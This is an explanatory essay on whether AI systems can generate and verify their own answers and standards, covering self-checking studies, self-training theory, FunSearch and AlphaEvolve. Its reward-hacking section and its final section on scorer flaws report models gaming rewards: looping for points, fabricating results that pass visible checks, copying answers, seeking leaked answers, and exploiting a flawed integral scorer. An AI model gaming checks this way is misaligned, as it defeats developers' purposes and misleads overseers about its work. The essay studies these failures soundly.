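# Generation and verification in AI: whether a system can set its own hypotheses and standards

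## Proposals, checks and standards

An artificial intelligence (AI) system that solves problems produces candidate answers, which must then be judged. People have usually done the judging, either directly or by writing a rule for a program to apply. Researchers have since built systems that take over more of the work. Some programs learn a game by playing against themselves (self-play), and some language models write their own practice problems. Other systems are rewarded for encountering what they cannot yet predict (curiosity), or write the criteria a model uses to grade answers. Their developers often describe such systems as learning without human supervision. How accurate that description is depends on which part of the work the system has taken over.

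A student learning algebra works through twenty exercises from a textbook and compares her answers with the key at the back. Her answers are proposals, which are anything that someone or something puts forward for judgement. The key is the standard, the rule or measure that decides whether a proposal succeeds. Whatever applies the standard is the checker (many AI papers say "verifier"). Here the student is also the checker, though the textbook's author wrote the key. When she runs out of exercises, she invents some. The rules of algebra still settle whether an answer is right, and she can confirm it by putting her value for x back into the equation. But some of her exercises are trivial and others hopeless, and sorting them is harder because she has to decide what makes an exercise good. She decides that a good exercise is one of a kind she gets right about half the time. She has now set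 a standard, which is different from making proposals or applying a standard that somebody else wrote.

If the student says she has "validated" her half-right rule, she could mean that she applied it, by going through her exercises and discarding those that break it. She could also mean that she tested whether the rule is useful. For example, she might have practised for a month on the exercises it selects while a classmate of similar ability practised from the textbook, and then both sat the same exam. The exam tests the rule because a bad enough result would give her a reason to change it. If she had only counted how many of the month's exercises met the rule, she would have applied it again without learning whether it was a good one.

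Most claims that a machine works independently of people are about applying a standard. For example, a program may run its own code against a set of tests, or a model may reread its essay against a list of criteria. Either may do this faster and more consistently than a person would. But the tests or criteria may be poor, and no one could tell that from how well the system applies them.

Philosophers of science asked an earlier form of this question about human scientists. Nineteenth-century writers already separated the generation of new knowledge from its validation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*. Reichenbach (1938), in *Experience and Prediction*, gave the two sides their lasting names: the context of discovery, or how a thinker in fact arrives at an idea, and the context of justification, or the reasoning that supports the idea in public.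 Popper (1959), in *The Problem of Induction*, held that there is a logic of testing theories but not of conceiving them. In his account, the scientist deduces predictions from a theory and compares them with experiment; a false prediction refutes the theory, and a true one supports it only temporarily. In a 1951 passage that Arabatzis quotes in *On the inextricability of the context of discovery*, Reichenbach denied that logical rules could ever give us a "discovery machine". Computers now generate many hypotheses, though by search and sampling rather than by the kind of rules Reichenbach had in mind, and those hypotheses still need testing. Neither context fully covers how standards are set. Reichenbach treated the purpose of inquiry as a decision, neither true nor false, and in a passage that Richardson reproduces in *Freedom in a Scientific Society*, he accepted that a person who studies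 science purely for pleasure makes no mistake.

If Reichenbach is right, no experiment could refute a final purpose. But most standards that people give AI systems are means to something else, as the half-right rule was a means to learning algebra, and an experiment could show that such a standard fails to serve its purpose.

### Four questions

The answers to four questions show what a system does for itself: who wrote the proposals, who wrote the standard, who or what applies the standard, and what could show that the standard is wrong.

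With a spell-checker, the user makes the proposals by typing words. Dictionary editors and programmers wrote the standard, a list of permitted words, and the program applies it without help. Evidence against the list is common, as when the program flags a correctly spelled surname or passes "form" where the user meant "from". A simple spell-checker cannot detect either case as an error in its list. The user notices the flagged surname and revises the standard by clicking "add to dictionary".

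IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, generated its own candidate moves from the rules of the game. It could not search to the end of the game, so it judged each move by searching through replies and counter-replies and scoring the positions it reached. As Sutton (2001) pointed out in *Verification, The Key to AI*, people had tuned the scoring function, and Deep Blue did not assess it. A run of lost games could have shown that the function was wrong, but Deep Blue's engineers would have had to draw that conclusion and change the function.

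Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, wrote that essay to argue that an AI system can maintain its knowledge only to the extent that it can verify that knowledge itself. If people have to find the errors, he reasoned, the system can grow no larger than they can monitor. His example of a program that had got further than Deep Blue was TD-Gammon, a champion backgammon player that assessed and improved its own scoring function. It could do this because backgammon has a standard above the scoring function, the rule that decides who has won. When the results of games differed from the function's forecasts, the program had grounds for changing the function. The winning rule was an outer standard, meaning one that people fix from outside the system and that is used to select among the standards the system learns or writes. TD-Gammon could not revise the winning rule,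 and nobody would want a backgammon program to do so.

### Language models and how they learn

Many of the newer systems are language models, which take a piece of text, the prompt, and assign a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. To produce an answer, the computer draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) therefore treats the model as a probability distribution over responses, written $\pi_\theta(\text{response} \mid \text{prompt})$, where $\theta$ denotes the model's adjustable numbers.

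A model's answers depend on random draws, so the same prompt can produce different answers, and sampling several often helps. Suppose a model solves a problem one time in ten. Ten independent samples will include at least one correct answer with probability $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. This is useful in practice only if something can pick out the correct answer. The generation-verification gap is the gain in quality from filtering or reweighting answers by a checker's scores.

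Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and reward. The system, called the agent, follows a policy, which Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* defines as the rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. After acting, the agent receives a number called the reward. An update then adjusts the policy to make actions that led to more reward more likely. For a language model, the situation is the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model.

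Textbook treatments put the reward outside the agent. In course slides from Vanderbilt University (2019), the environment sends the reward, which defines the goal. The policy therefore makes the proposals, and the learner takes the reward as a given standard. More ambitious designs can keep this arrangement. Sutton's later Oak architecture is a plan for an agent that starts with no knowledge of any particular world and forms its own abstractions from experience. According to The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says the AI industry has lost its way*, Oak is still based on the assumption that every goal comes down to maximising a single reward number.

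In mathematics and programming a computer can often work out the reward, and the method then goes by the name of reinforcement learning with verifiable, or checkable, rewards. *DéjàQ* (2026) states the quantity that such training maximises:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(x)}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big) \right]$$

Here $x$ is a problem and $y$ is an answer that the model samples. The reward $r$ is 1 if the answer passes and 0 if it fails. Passing may mean matching a known answer in mathematics or satisfying a suite of tests in programming. The second term measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy, often the model before this stage of training, and $\beta$ sets how heavily the drift counts against it. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means that training maximises the average over the answers the model would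 give.

One common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimisation, samples several answers to the same problem and compares their rewards. If two answers out of eight pass, and a pass earns 1 and a failure 0, the average reward is 0.25. The two passing answers are then 0.75 above the average and the six failing ones 0.25 below it, so the update makes the passing answers more likely and the failing ones less likely. (The usual version also rescales these differences by the spread of the rewards.) When all eight pass or all eight fail, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the comparison. This is one reason researchers look for problems of medium difficulty.

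Usually, people write the problems and the known answers or tests, the model writes its own answers, and a program checks the model's answers against the known answers or tests. The formula alone can't be used to detect a faulty test, because a faulty test returns ones and zeros just as a sound one does.

The strictest checker in wide use for mathematics is a proof assistant, such as Lean, which checks proofs written in a formal language. A person or a model writes out a theorem and its proof, and a small core program, the kernel, accepts the proof only if every step follows by the rules of Lean's logic. The kernel will reject a proof with a gap that a human referee might miss, but it cannot establish whether the formal theorem matches the one the mathematician had in mind. Subtraction is a known source of mismatches. In Lean, 3 − 5 equals 0 on the natural numbers, so a careless translation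 can turn a false claim into a provable one. Lean would then correctly certify a proof of the wrong theorem, and someone would have to compare the formal and informal statements to find the mistake.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means scoring well on a standard in a way that defeats the purpose people set it for. A much-cited example, from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), is the boat-racing game Coast Runners. The agent was meant to finish the race quickly, but it also received reward for hitting green blocks along the course. DeepMind (2020) explains that the best policy under that reward was to go in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly.

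*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes $r^*$, what the developers want but cannot measure directly, from $\tilde{r}$, the reward they can compute. Reward hacking occurs when training shifts the model towards outputs that raise $\tilde{r}$ while lowering $r^*$. Early in training the two tend to rise together. Stronger optimisation then drives the model towards unusual outputs, where $\tilde{r}$ is a poor guide to $r^*$. Goodhart's law is the general principle that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

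Checkable rewards can still measure the wrong thing. Wang and colleagues point out that a reward based only on the final answer gives full marks to both a sound derivation and a lucky guess with invented working. This may not matter to a user who needs only the answer, but it matters to one who needs to trust the method.

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tried to measure how often models take such shortcuts. He gave 13 models multi-step computing tasks that could be solved honestly but also offered opportunities to cheat, and recorded exploit rates from 0% to 13.9%. Two of the models, both from DeepSeek, had the same architecture and initial training. The one that DeepSeek then trained mainly on example answers had an exploit rate of 0.6%, while the one it trained by reinforcement learning had a rate of 13.9%. This fits the suspicion that reinforcement learning encourages the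 behaviour, but the two models also differ in other parts of their later training. The samples are small too, with 40 single tasks and 35 chains of tasks per model, so the 0.6% rate probably represents no more than one or two episodes.

Thaman could count the exploits because he had evidence beyond the checks the models could see. His grader recomputed the results outside the agents' workspace, and a separate program went through logs of what each agent had read, written and run. In one episode, a model made up its results and passed every visible check, and only the hidden recomputation exposed it. In another, a model submitted a correct answer that it had copied, which only the log revealed.

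A model may still look for a shortcut after it has been closed off. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, tested coding models in an environment where the answer could not leak, and nearly every model still tried to recover it, mostly on the hardest problems. Gui infers from the models' behavior after training that they learned this in training environments where the answer did leak and finding it earned the same reward as working it out. If this is correct, a developer who repairs the tests after training will still have a model that learned from the faulty ones.

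## Is checking an answer easier than producing one?

Test suites and proof assistants can check answers in only a few fields. In other fields, developers often ask a language model to judge answers, sometimes the same model that wrote them. They usually justify this by saying that checking an answer is easier than producing one. If so, a model could pick out its own good answers and train on them.

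The idea is clearest in computer science, where it underlies the class of problems called NP. A problem belongs to NP if a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. One example is the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which is to find a round trip on a map of towns and roads that visits every town exactly once. A program can check a proposed trip through 20 towns by confirming that each town appears once and that the 20 roads it uses are on the map. To find a trip, the program may have to search among 19!/2 possible orders, or about 6 × 10¹⁶. Good algorithms are far faster than trying every order, but nobody has found one that is fast on every map. Most computer scientists believe none exists, though nobody has proved it.

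A language model may still check answers badly. The theory guarantees that a fast checking program exists, but a language model is not that program. It writes "correct" or "incorrect" the way it writes anything else, by drawing likely tokens, and it can do so without looking up all 20 roads. Many of the questions people ask language models also have no quick check of this kind.

A model can learn to check answers without learning to produce them. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Pythia-1B, on pairs of routes through a graph, where only one route in each pair was a Hamiltonian cycle. They scored a route by how much training had raised its probability. On new graphs the model scored the true cycle higher in 99.3% of pairs, yet it could not generate a single correct cycle. This happened because the score depends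 on the relative change in a route's probability, which can be large even when the route remains very unlikely. If training raises a correct route's probability from one in a billion to one in a hundred million and leaves those of wrong routes unchanged, the correct route will always score higher, but the model would still need about a hundred million samples to produce it. The researchers had already sorted the routes in the training pairs into right and wrong.

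Models without such training have done worse, even on problems whose answers seem easy to check. In graph colouring, the solver must colour the points of a graph so that no two connected points match. One graph in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) has 14 points and 17 connections. There are nearly 4.8 million ways to colour it with three colours, but checking one takes only 17 comparisons. *GPT-4 Doesn't Know It's Wrong* (2023) tested self-criticism on graph colouring because proposed colourings are easy to verify, and concluded that GPT-4 failed to detect its own errors. *Evaluating the Systematic Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models through Graph Coloring* (2025) reports that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, decisively outperform standard models at solving such problems, although they share some weaknesses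 in exploring the possibilities.

A looser version of the argument covers reasoning in general. According to *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026), a model that generates a solution has to find a chain of deductions that fits together, while a checker only has to confirm that a given chain is valid. That is plausible, but long chains are also hard to check. If a model has an independent 2% chance of misjudging each step, it would judge all the steps of a fifty-step proof correctly only about 36% of the time.

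### Measuring the gap

Whether a particular model checks well enough to be useful is therefore a matter for experiment. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, defined the generation-verification gap as

$$\mathrm{gap}(f,g) = J\big(f[w(\hat u_g)]\big) - J(f)$$

$f$ is the model that generates answers, and $g$ is the model that checks them. $J(f)$ is the average quality of $f$'s answers according to the true standard $u$. In mathematics, $u$ is 1 if the final answer matches the answer key and 0 otherwise. The checker does not have the key, so it gives each answer a score $\hat u_g$, which is its estimate of $u$. The function $w$ turns that score into a weight, and $f[w(\hat u_g)]$ is the distribution produced by multiplying each answer's probability by its weight and rescaling the total to 1. In the simplest case, $w$ removes failing answers by giving them weight 0 and gives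 passing answers weight 1.

The paper's example is a question about a babysitter who earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes. The model gives five answers, and three of them reach the correct figure of $10, so its accuracy is 60%. The checker passes two of the correct answers and rejects the third. It also passes a wrong answer, which treats 50 minutes as half an hour and adds a $2 bonus that the question never mentioned. Despite these two mistakes, the checker is useful because two of the three answers it passes are correct. That is an accuracy of 66.7%, so the gap is 6.7 percentage points.

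A model that is already right 99% of the time can gain at most one percentage point, however good its checker. Song and colleagues therefore also calculated a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the room left for improvement. In the babysitting example, the gain is 6.7 points out of a possible 40, so the relative gap is about 17%.

The researchers sampled 128 answers to every question in two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K (1,320 school word problems) and MATH (5,000 harder competition problems), and had a model check each answer once. The models came from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families and had been through only pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The researchers tried several ways of checking. One measured the probability that the model gave to the word "Correct", another had the model reason in writing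 and then give a score, and a third paired answers off in a knockout tournament.

Almost no checking method helped the smallest models, even though they could solve some of the problems. In larger models, with a suitable method such as written reasoning followed by a score, the relative gap grew steadily with the amount of computation used in pre-training, while the plain gap showed no such trend. Checking therefore removed a larger share of the remaining errors in larger models. The results also depended on the type of check, and different methods often disagreed about the same answers. Keeping only the answers that passed several checks usually worked better than relying on one. The written scores were generous, with 10 out of 10 the most common mark in every model.

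Song and colleagues then had models of different sizes check one another's answers. The table shows the gap in percentage points for Qwen-2 models on GSM8K, where the checking model scores each answer by the probability it gives to the word "Correct". Model sizes are in billions of parameters.

| Generator | Checker: 0.5 | Checker: 1.5 | Checker: 7 | Checker: 72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.39 | 8.41 | 13.38 | 24.91 |
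| 1.5 | 5.16 | 5.27 | 11.84 | 21.60 |
| 7 | 4.88 | 5.29 | 4.66 | 11.48 |
| 72 | −4.10 | −1.51 | 0.98 | 2.38 |

Larger checkers generally help more, and larger generators generally gain less because their mistakes are harder to spot. When the smallest model checked the largest one's answers, filtering lowered accuracy by about four points. Small models generally fail to improve by checking their own answers, but the smallest model here was one of the exceptions, gaining 3.39 points.

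Sudoku gives the most direct test of the argument from NP, because the general puzzle is a standard example of a problem that appears much harder to solve than to check. Song and colleagues used four-by-four grids. Qwen-2 models with 7 billion parameters or fewer still gained essentially nothing from checking their own answers, while the 72-billion model solved 8.8% of the puzzles and gained 17 points from checking. The researchers suspect that pre-training data contains many examples of mathematical marking but very few of sudoku marking, so smaller models cannot follow even a simple checking procedure.

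### How far self-checking can take a model

A developer can filter a model's answers, train the model on those that pass, and repeat the process. When Song and colleagues did this with Qwen-1.5 models on GSM8K, the generation-verification gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate in models of different sizes. Accuracy rose, but some of the early rise came from the models learning to use the required answer format.

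The answers also became less varied. The researchers counted a question as solved if at least one of $k$ samples was correct. Over successive rounds, the share of solved questions rose for small $k$ and fell for large $k$. The models had become more reliable on questions they could usually answer, but had stopped producing some of the correct answers they had occasionally found before. A likely cause is that the checker rejected rare correct answers, so training pushed the model towards a common wrong one.

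A model can improve by training on its own output, even though the data-processing inequality, a result in information theory, implies that processing cannot add information the model did not already hold. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, propose that the model holds useful knowledge that ordinary sampling does not bring out, and that self-training makes this knowledge easier to reach.

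Suppose a language model begins an answer with word A with probability 0.6 or word B with probability 0.4. After A, three continuations are equally likely, so each complete answer that starts with A has a probability of 0.2. After B, one continuation has a probability of 0.9, so that complete answer has a probability of 0.36. A program that always picks the most likely next word will start with A and miss the most likely complete answer. A computer can find the probability of any given answer by multiplying the probabilities of its words, but finding the most probable of all possible long answers is, in the worst case, at least as hard as any problem in NP. Checking is easier than producing in this case, but the computer is checking only the model's own confidence.

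Huang and colleagues use the name sharpening for any process that shifts a model towards the answers it is most certain of. Their simplest measure of certainty is

$$r_{\text{self}}(y \mid x) = \log \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$$

where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the model before self-training, $x$ the question and $y$ the complete answer. One algorithm samples several answers to each question, keeps the most probable, and trains the model to produce it directly. For this to help, the answers that a model finds most probable must also tend to be the best. Training on agreement among samples relies on a similar assumption. The researchers tested it without any training on seven models and six tasks. Choosing the most probable of 50 samples often gave better accuracy than picking the likeliest word at each step.

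The assumption also sets the ceiling. Where a model's most probable answer is wrong, perfect sharpening would make the model give that wrong answer nearly every time. Reaching the ceiling can also be expensive. Huang and colleagues define a coverage coefficient,

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^\star(x)\mid x)}\right]$$

where $y^\star(x)$ is the most probable answer to question $x$. If that answer has a probability of one in a thousand on every question, the coefficient is 1,000. They prove that, in the worst case, the number of samples needed by any method that only samples and scores answers from the original model grows at least in proportion to this coefficient. A reinforcement learning method that deliberately explores unusual answers can sometimes avoid this cost, but it still trains the model towards the same $y^\star$.

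A second theory concerns the speed at which self-training levels off. Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, track the model's average uncertainty about an answer it samples, $U_s$, and about the answer it selects after checking several, $U_v$. Lower values count as greater ability. They assume that the difference between the two drives learning:

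$$\frac{dU_s}{dt} = -\alpha E, \qquad \frac{dU_v}{dt} = -\beta E, \qquad E \approx k\,(U_s - U_v) - b$$

Here $t$ counts passes through the training data, $k$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the results, and $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, so the model improves faster as a solver than as a checker. As the difference shrinks, learning slows, and both uncertainties approach their limits exponentially. The limit for the solver is

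$$U_{s,\infty} = U_{s,0} - \frac{\alpha}{\alpha-\beta}\left(U_{s,0} - U_{v,0} - \frac{b}{k}\right)$$

where the subscript 0 marks starting values. If the solver starts at 10 and the checker at 6, the solver improves twice as fast, and $b$ is zero, the two meet at 2 and learning stops. In this model, a larger starting gap for a given checker leads to a better final solver.

Over ten passes with the model Phi-4-mini, exponential curves explained more than 90% of the variation in measured uncertainty. This is modest support, because many processes that level off look exponential over ten points, and Sun and colleagues chose the equations by analogy with potential energy in physics rather than deriving them from how neural networks learn. Uncertainty is also a doubtful measure of ability, because a model can be confidently wrong. Accuracy on the MATH training questions also rose, from 30.3% to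 45.1%, though some of that gain may come from better formatting, as in the Qwen experiments.

The theory also implies that outside help should raise the ceiling if it improves the checker. Sun and colleagues replaced some of the self-selected answers with answers from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3. On MATH, this added an average of 1.2 points for Phi-4-mini and 3.4 for Llama-3.2-3B compared with self-training alone. On GSM8K, where self-training had already brought both models close to DeepSeek-V3's 91%, Phi-4-mini gained 0.1 points and Llama lost 0.8. Whether the outside answers came early or late in training made little difference.

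### Mistakes in a model's own work

In these experiments, the checker usually judges a finished answer. Detecting a mistake partway through one's own answer is a different task, and language models have often been bad at it. Tsui's *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compares how models handle the same error in text supplied from outside and in what appears to be their own answer so far. Models often corrected the error in the outside text but continued without correcting it in their own. This blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 openly available models that had not been trained for extended reasoning.

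The models evidently had the knowledge to correct many of these errors. On one set of problems, they used 179.5% more words that introduce a correction when the error came from outside than when it was their own. When Tsui inserted such a word into a model's answer, the model could correct mistakes it had otherwise left uncorrected. Tsui attributes the problem partly to training data with few examples of writers correcting their own errors. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) offers a mathematical model of the effect.

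Asking a model to review its own answer can make the answer worse. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which models changed correct answers to incorrect ones. It also summarises a survey by Kamoi and colleagues that found no successful self-correction from prompted feedback except on unusually suitable tasks. The paper proposes having the model review the work in a new session, where the work looks like somebody else's. That might avoid the blind spot, but the study did not measure the blind spot directly.

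If checking were just an easier part of producing, a model that learned to produce better answers should also get better at checking. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on three Qwen2.5 models in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*. They trained one copy of each model to solve mathematics problems and another only to judge whether its own solutions were correct, then had the models judge solutions written by a different model.

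| Model size (billions) | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Training to solve problems barely changed the smallest model's ability to check answers and made the middle one worse at it. Copies trained to check answers solved problems about as well as copies trained to solve them. Across six mathematics tests, the copies trained to check averaged 21.7% accuracy against 20.2% for those trained to solve in the smallest model, 29.5% against 28.5% in the middle one, and 38.4% against 38.9% in the largest. The copies trained to check also wrote shorter solutions, with the largest using about a quarter as many tokens as its counterpart trained to solve.

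Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to generate does not bring a matching improvement in self-checking, while learning to self-check does improve generation. The table supports this for the two smaller models. At 7 billion parameters, though, the difference is small: training to solve improved judgement by 4.4 points, and training to check improved it by 5.0. All three models are small by 2026 standards, so the result may not hold for larger ones. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ReVeal*, reach a similar conclusion for programming. They argue that rewarding only the final outcome leaves self-checking unreliable, and they train self-checking explicitly.

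The models trained by Chen and colleagues also had help learning to check solutions. A program compared each solution's final answer with a reference answer and labelled the solution "correct" or "incorrect", and the models learned to predict those labels.

### Questions of fact

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) found in *The Future of Facts* that models learn to confirm a fact before they can produce it. Even so, checking seems least likely to help with trivia. Song and colleagues found gaps of less than one percentage point on 3,610 factual questions, even for a model that answered 41% of them correctly.

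Researchers invented 150 facts, such as that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari, and trained eight models on reworded statements of them. Because the facts were new, the researchers knew exactly how often each one had appeared in a model's training. The models could usually judge whether a proposed cure was right before they could name the cure themselves. Later training on unrelated facts damaged their ability to name the cure much more than their ability to judge one. When the researchers retrained the models on changed facts, the models gave the new answer when asked but accepted both the old and new answers when checking. The new training text contained no statement that the old answers were false.

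The two studies measured different things. Song and colleagues had models judge their own answers, and a model that gives a false answer because it doesn't know a fact often can't tell that the answer is false. Davidson and colleagues mainly had models judge answers proposed by others, including true answers that the model could not have produced itself. Similarly, a person who cannot remember a name may still recognise it in a list, but only if the list includes it.

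The same pattern appeared in GPT 5.4, then one of OpenAI's flagship models. When asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, it was right about half the time. When asked to check scores, it accepted 80% of correct ones and rejected 88% of incorrect ones. Suppose Alice, who is right, and Bob, who is wrong, each ask it to confirm their version. Davidson and colleagues calculate that it would back only Alice 70% of the time and only Bob 2.4% of the time, and would otherwise accept both or neither. They multiply the separate rates, which assumes the two judgements are independent. Checking is also easier to get right by chance, since random guessing gets half of all yes-or-no questions right and almost no basketball scores. The model averaged 84% on the checking questions, which is 34 points above guessing, out of a possible 50.

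### Whose standard the gap uses

In each of these experiments the researchers had the right answers. Song and colleagues used the answer keys of GSM8K and MATH, and Davidson and colleagues had written the facts themselves. Calculating the gap requires the right answers because $J$ is an average of the true standard $u$. A model working alone has only its own scores $\hat u_g$, and it cannot calculate from them whether filtering has improved its answers. Song and colleagues note that developers can make even a checker whose scores tend to be opposite to the truth useful by reversing its weights, if they have a small set of correctly labelled answers. They need those labels to find out that the weights should be reversed.

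The term "self-improvement" can hide this dependence. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) defines it as improvement without continuous human involvement, and explicitly allows outside checkers, reward models and teacher models. Under that definition, a system can count as improving itself even if every judgement of success comes from a standard people wrote.

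Using this gap as a measure also assumes that $u$ is a good standard. Suppose the answer key to the babysitting question wrongly gave $6, the pay for half an hour. One of the model's five answers was $6, so its measured accuracy would be 20%. A checker with the same error as the key would pass only that answer and raise accuracy to 100%, a gap of 80 points. A checker that correctly passed the three answers of $10 would lower accuracy to zero, a gap of minus 20. The mistaken checker would score higher until someone recalculated the pay and corrected the key.

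## Search and game-playing under a fixed scoring rule

When a program can score proposals reliably, a language model does not have to judge its own work. The model can write thousands of proposals, most of them bad, and the program will pick out the good ones. Board-game programs use an older version of this arrangement, playing millions of games against themselves under rules that determine who won. In both cases the system makes all the proposals, but people supply the final standard for judging them.

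### Searching for programs

Google DeepMind's FunSearch was an early success of this kind. In *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) applied it to the cap set problem, which resembles the card game Set. A card in Set has four features, each with three possible values, and three cards form a "set" if every feature is either the same on all three or different on all three. The problem is to find the largest collection of cards that contains no set, for cards with any number of features. Mathematicians know the exact answer only for up to six features.

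The researchers supplied a scoring function, which returns the size of a collection, and a skeleton program. The skeleton starts with no cards and repeatedly adds the highest-priority card that would not complete a set. The language model rewrites only the function that assigns the priorities, so even a bad function produces a valid collection, though a small one.

In each round, FunSearch picks two earlier versions of the function, favouring those with high scores, and puts them in the prompt in order of score. The model writes a third version. FunSearch runs it, discards it if it crashes or takes too long, and otherwise stores it with its score. To keep the versions varied, FunSearch divides them into separate populations. Every four hours it clears the worse half of the populations and restarts each from the best function in one of the survivors. The model is not trained during the search,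 which used about a million samples, so all the progress accumulates in the stored functions.

With eight features there are 3⁸ = 6,561 cards. The largest known collection without a set had 496 cards, and FunSearch found one with 512. Only 4 of 140 runs found one that large, but one was enough because anyone can check the result. A program can take each of the 130,816 pairs of cards in the collection, work out the one card that would complete a set, and confirm that this card is not in the collection.

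Romera-Paredes and colleagues also improved a lower bound on how fast the largest collection grows as features are added. A program that FunSearch wrote raised the bound from 2.2180 to 2.2184, and when the researchers read the program, they noticed a symmetry in it. They then restricted the search to symmetric objects, keeping the same definition of success, and reached 2.2202, still far below the proven upper bound of 2.756.

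In another experiment, the score covered only a sample of the cases that mattered. The task was to pack items into as few bins as possible as they arrived. FunSearch developed its packing rule on small problems, and the researchers then tried it on larger ones. On the largest of four public problem sets, the rule used 2.47% more bins than a theoretical minimum, while a common rule called best fit used 4.94% more. Trying the rule on larger problems also tested the scoring standard, because a poor result would have shown that success on small problems did not reliably predict success on large ones.

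### AlphaEvolve

FunSearch's successor, AlphaEvolve, can rewrite whole files of code and needs thousands of samples where FunSearch used millions. In a diagram in *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) show the human defining "What?" and AlphaEvolve figuring out "How?". The user marks the parts of a program that AlphaEvolve may change and writes a function that returns one or more scores. The user can also have a language model grade qualities that are hard to score with code, such as simplicity.

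AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two four-by-four matrices, or grids of numbers. The school method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen published a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with 7 multiplications instead of 8. Treating a four-by-four matrix as a two-by-two arrangement of blocks reduces the total to 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 and works for complex numbers. Novikov and colleagues note that methods with fewer than 49 already existed, but that they cannot be applied block by block to larger matrices.

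The programs evolved in the search adjust decimal numbers to reduce an error, so they could easily produce a method that is only nearly right. The scorer rounded each number to the nearest whole number or half before checking the method, so that any method that passed would be exact.

In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. It improved slightly on the best known result in 23 and matched it in 36, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).

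| Problem | Previous best | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Equal spheres that can touch a central one in 11 dimensions (more is better) | 592 | 593 |
| Upper bound on a constant for overlapping functions (less is better) | 1.50992 | 1.5032 |
| Upper bound on the size of difference bases, sets of integers whose differences cover a range (less is better) | 2.6571 | 2.6390 |

Even a weak proposer can be useful if the scorer is dependable. On the problem of overlapping functions, the cheapest way to beat the published bound was to run a small model many times, which cost a few dollars in total. On a harder problem, the small model failed to find the most elaborate constructions.

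People also contributed more than the scoring function. AlphaEvolve could not improve the bound for difference bases until the researchers showed it code for a known construction. In another problem, telling it that a better result was possible was enough for it to find one. Georgiev and colleagues report that specialists in a problem always got much better results from AlphaEvolve than other users did, and that setting up a problem took up to a few hours on average, which fits problems where success is already precisely defined. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

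Other groups have reproduced much of AlphaEvolve's performance. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on 5 of 9 benchmarks. *AlphaEvolve* (2026), Google DeepMind's own account of the system's first year of use, lists applications in chip design, logistics and electricity grids. In the grid application, AlphaEvolve helped raise how often a neural network found workable solutions to a power-flow problem from 14% to over 88%.

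### Flaws in the scorer

The first problem that Georgiev and colleagues attempted shows what happens when a supplied scorer has a flaw. The task was to find a function $f$ that makes this ratio as large as possible:

$$\frac{\min_{0\le t\le 1}\int f(x)\,f(x+t)\,dx}{\left(\int |f(x)|\,dx\right)^2}$$

The numerator is the overlap between $f$ and a shifted copy of itself, at the shift where they overlap least. Mathematicians had found functions that reach about 0.37 and proved that none can exceed 0.411.

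The researchers let AlphaEvolve propose any function, and their scoring program estimated the integrals numerically. Such estimates are easy to inflate. If a program estimates the area under a curve from its height at ten evenly spaced points, for instance, a curve that is zero almost everywhere but has a very narrow spike at each of those points will get a large estimate, although its true area is close to zero. AlphaEvolve always ended up with highly irregular functions that exploited the scorer's method of integration and received impossibly high scores.

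Georgiev and colleagues noticed and reported the problem but did not rerun the task with a repaired scorer. They recommend allowing only bounded step functions with steps of a fixed width, an approach that had worked on several neighbouring problems. The area under such a function is exactly the sum of each step's height times its width, so the estimate has no error to exploit.

AlphaEvolve could not have made this correction from its scores, because a function with a wrongly high score looked like a success. The mathematicians had a proof that the ratio could not exceed 0.411, so they could recognise an absurd score. On a problem with no proven upper bound, a smaller error might have been mistaken for a new record.

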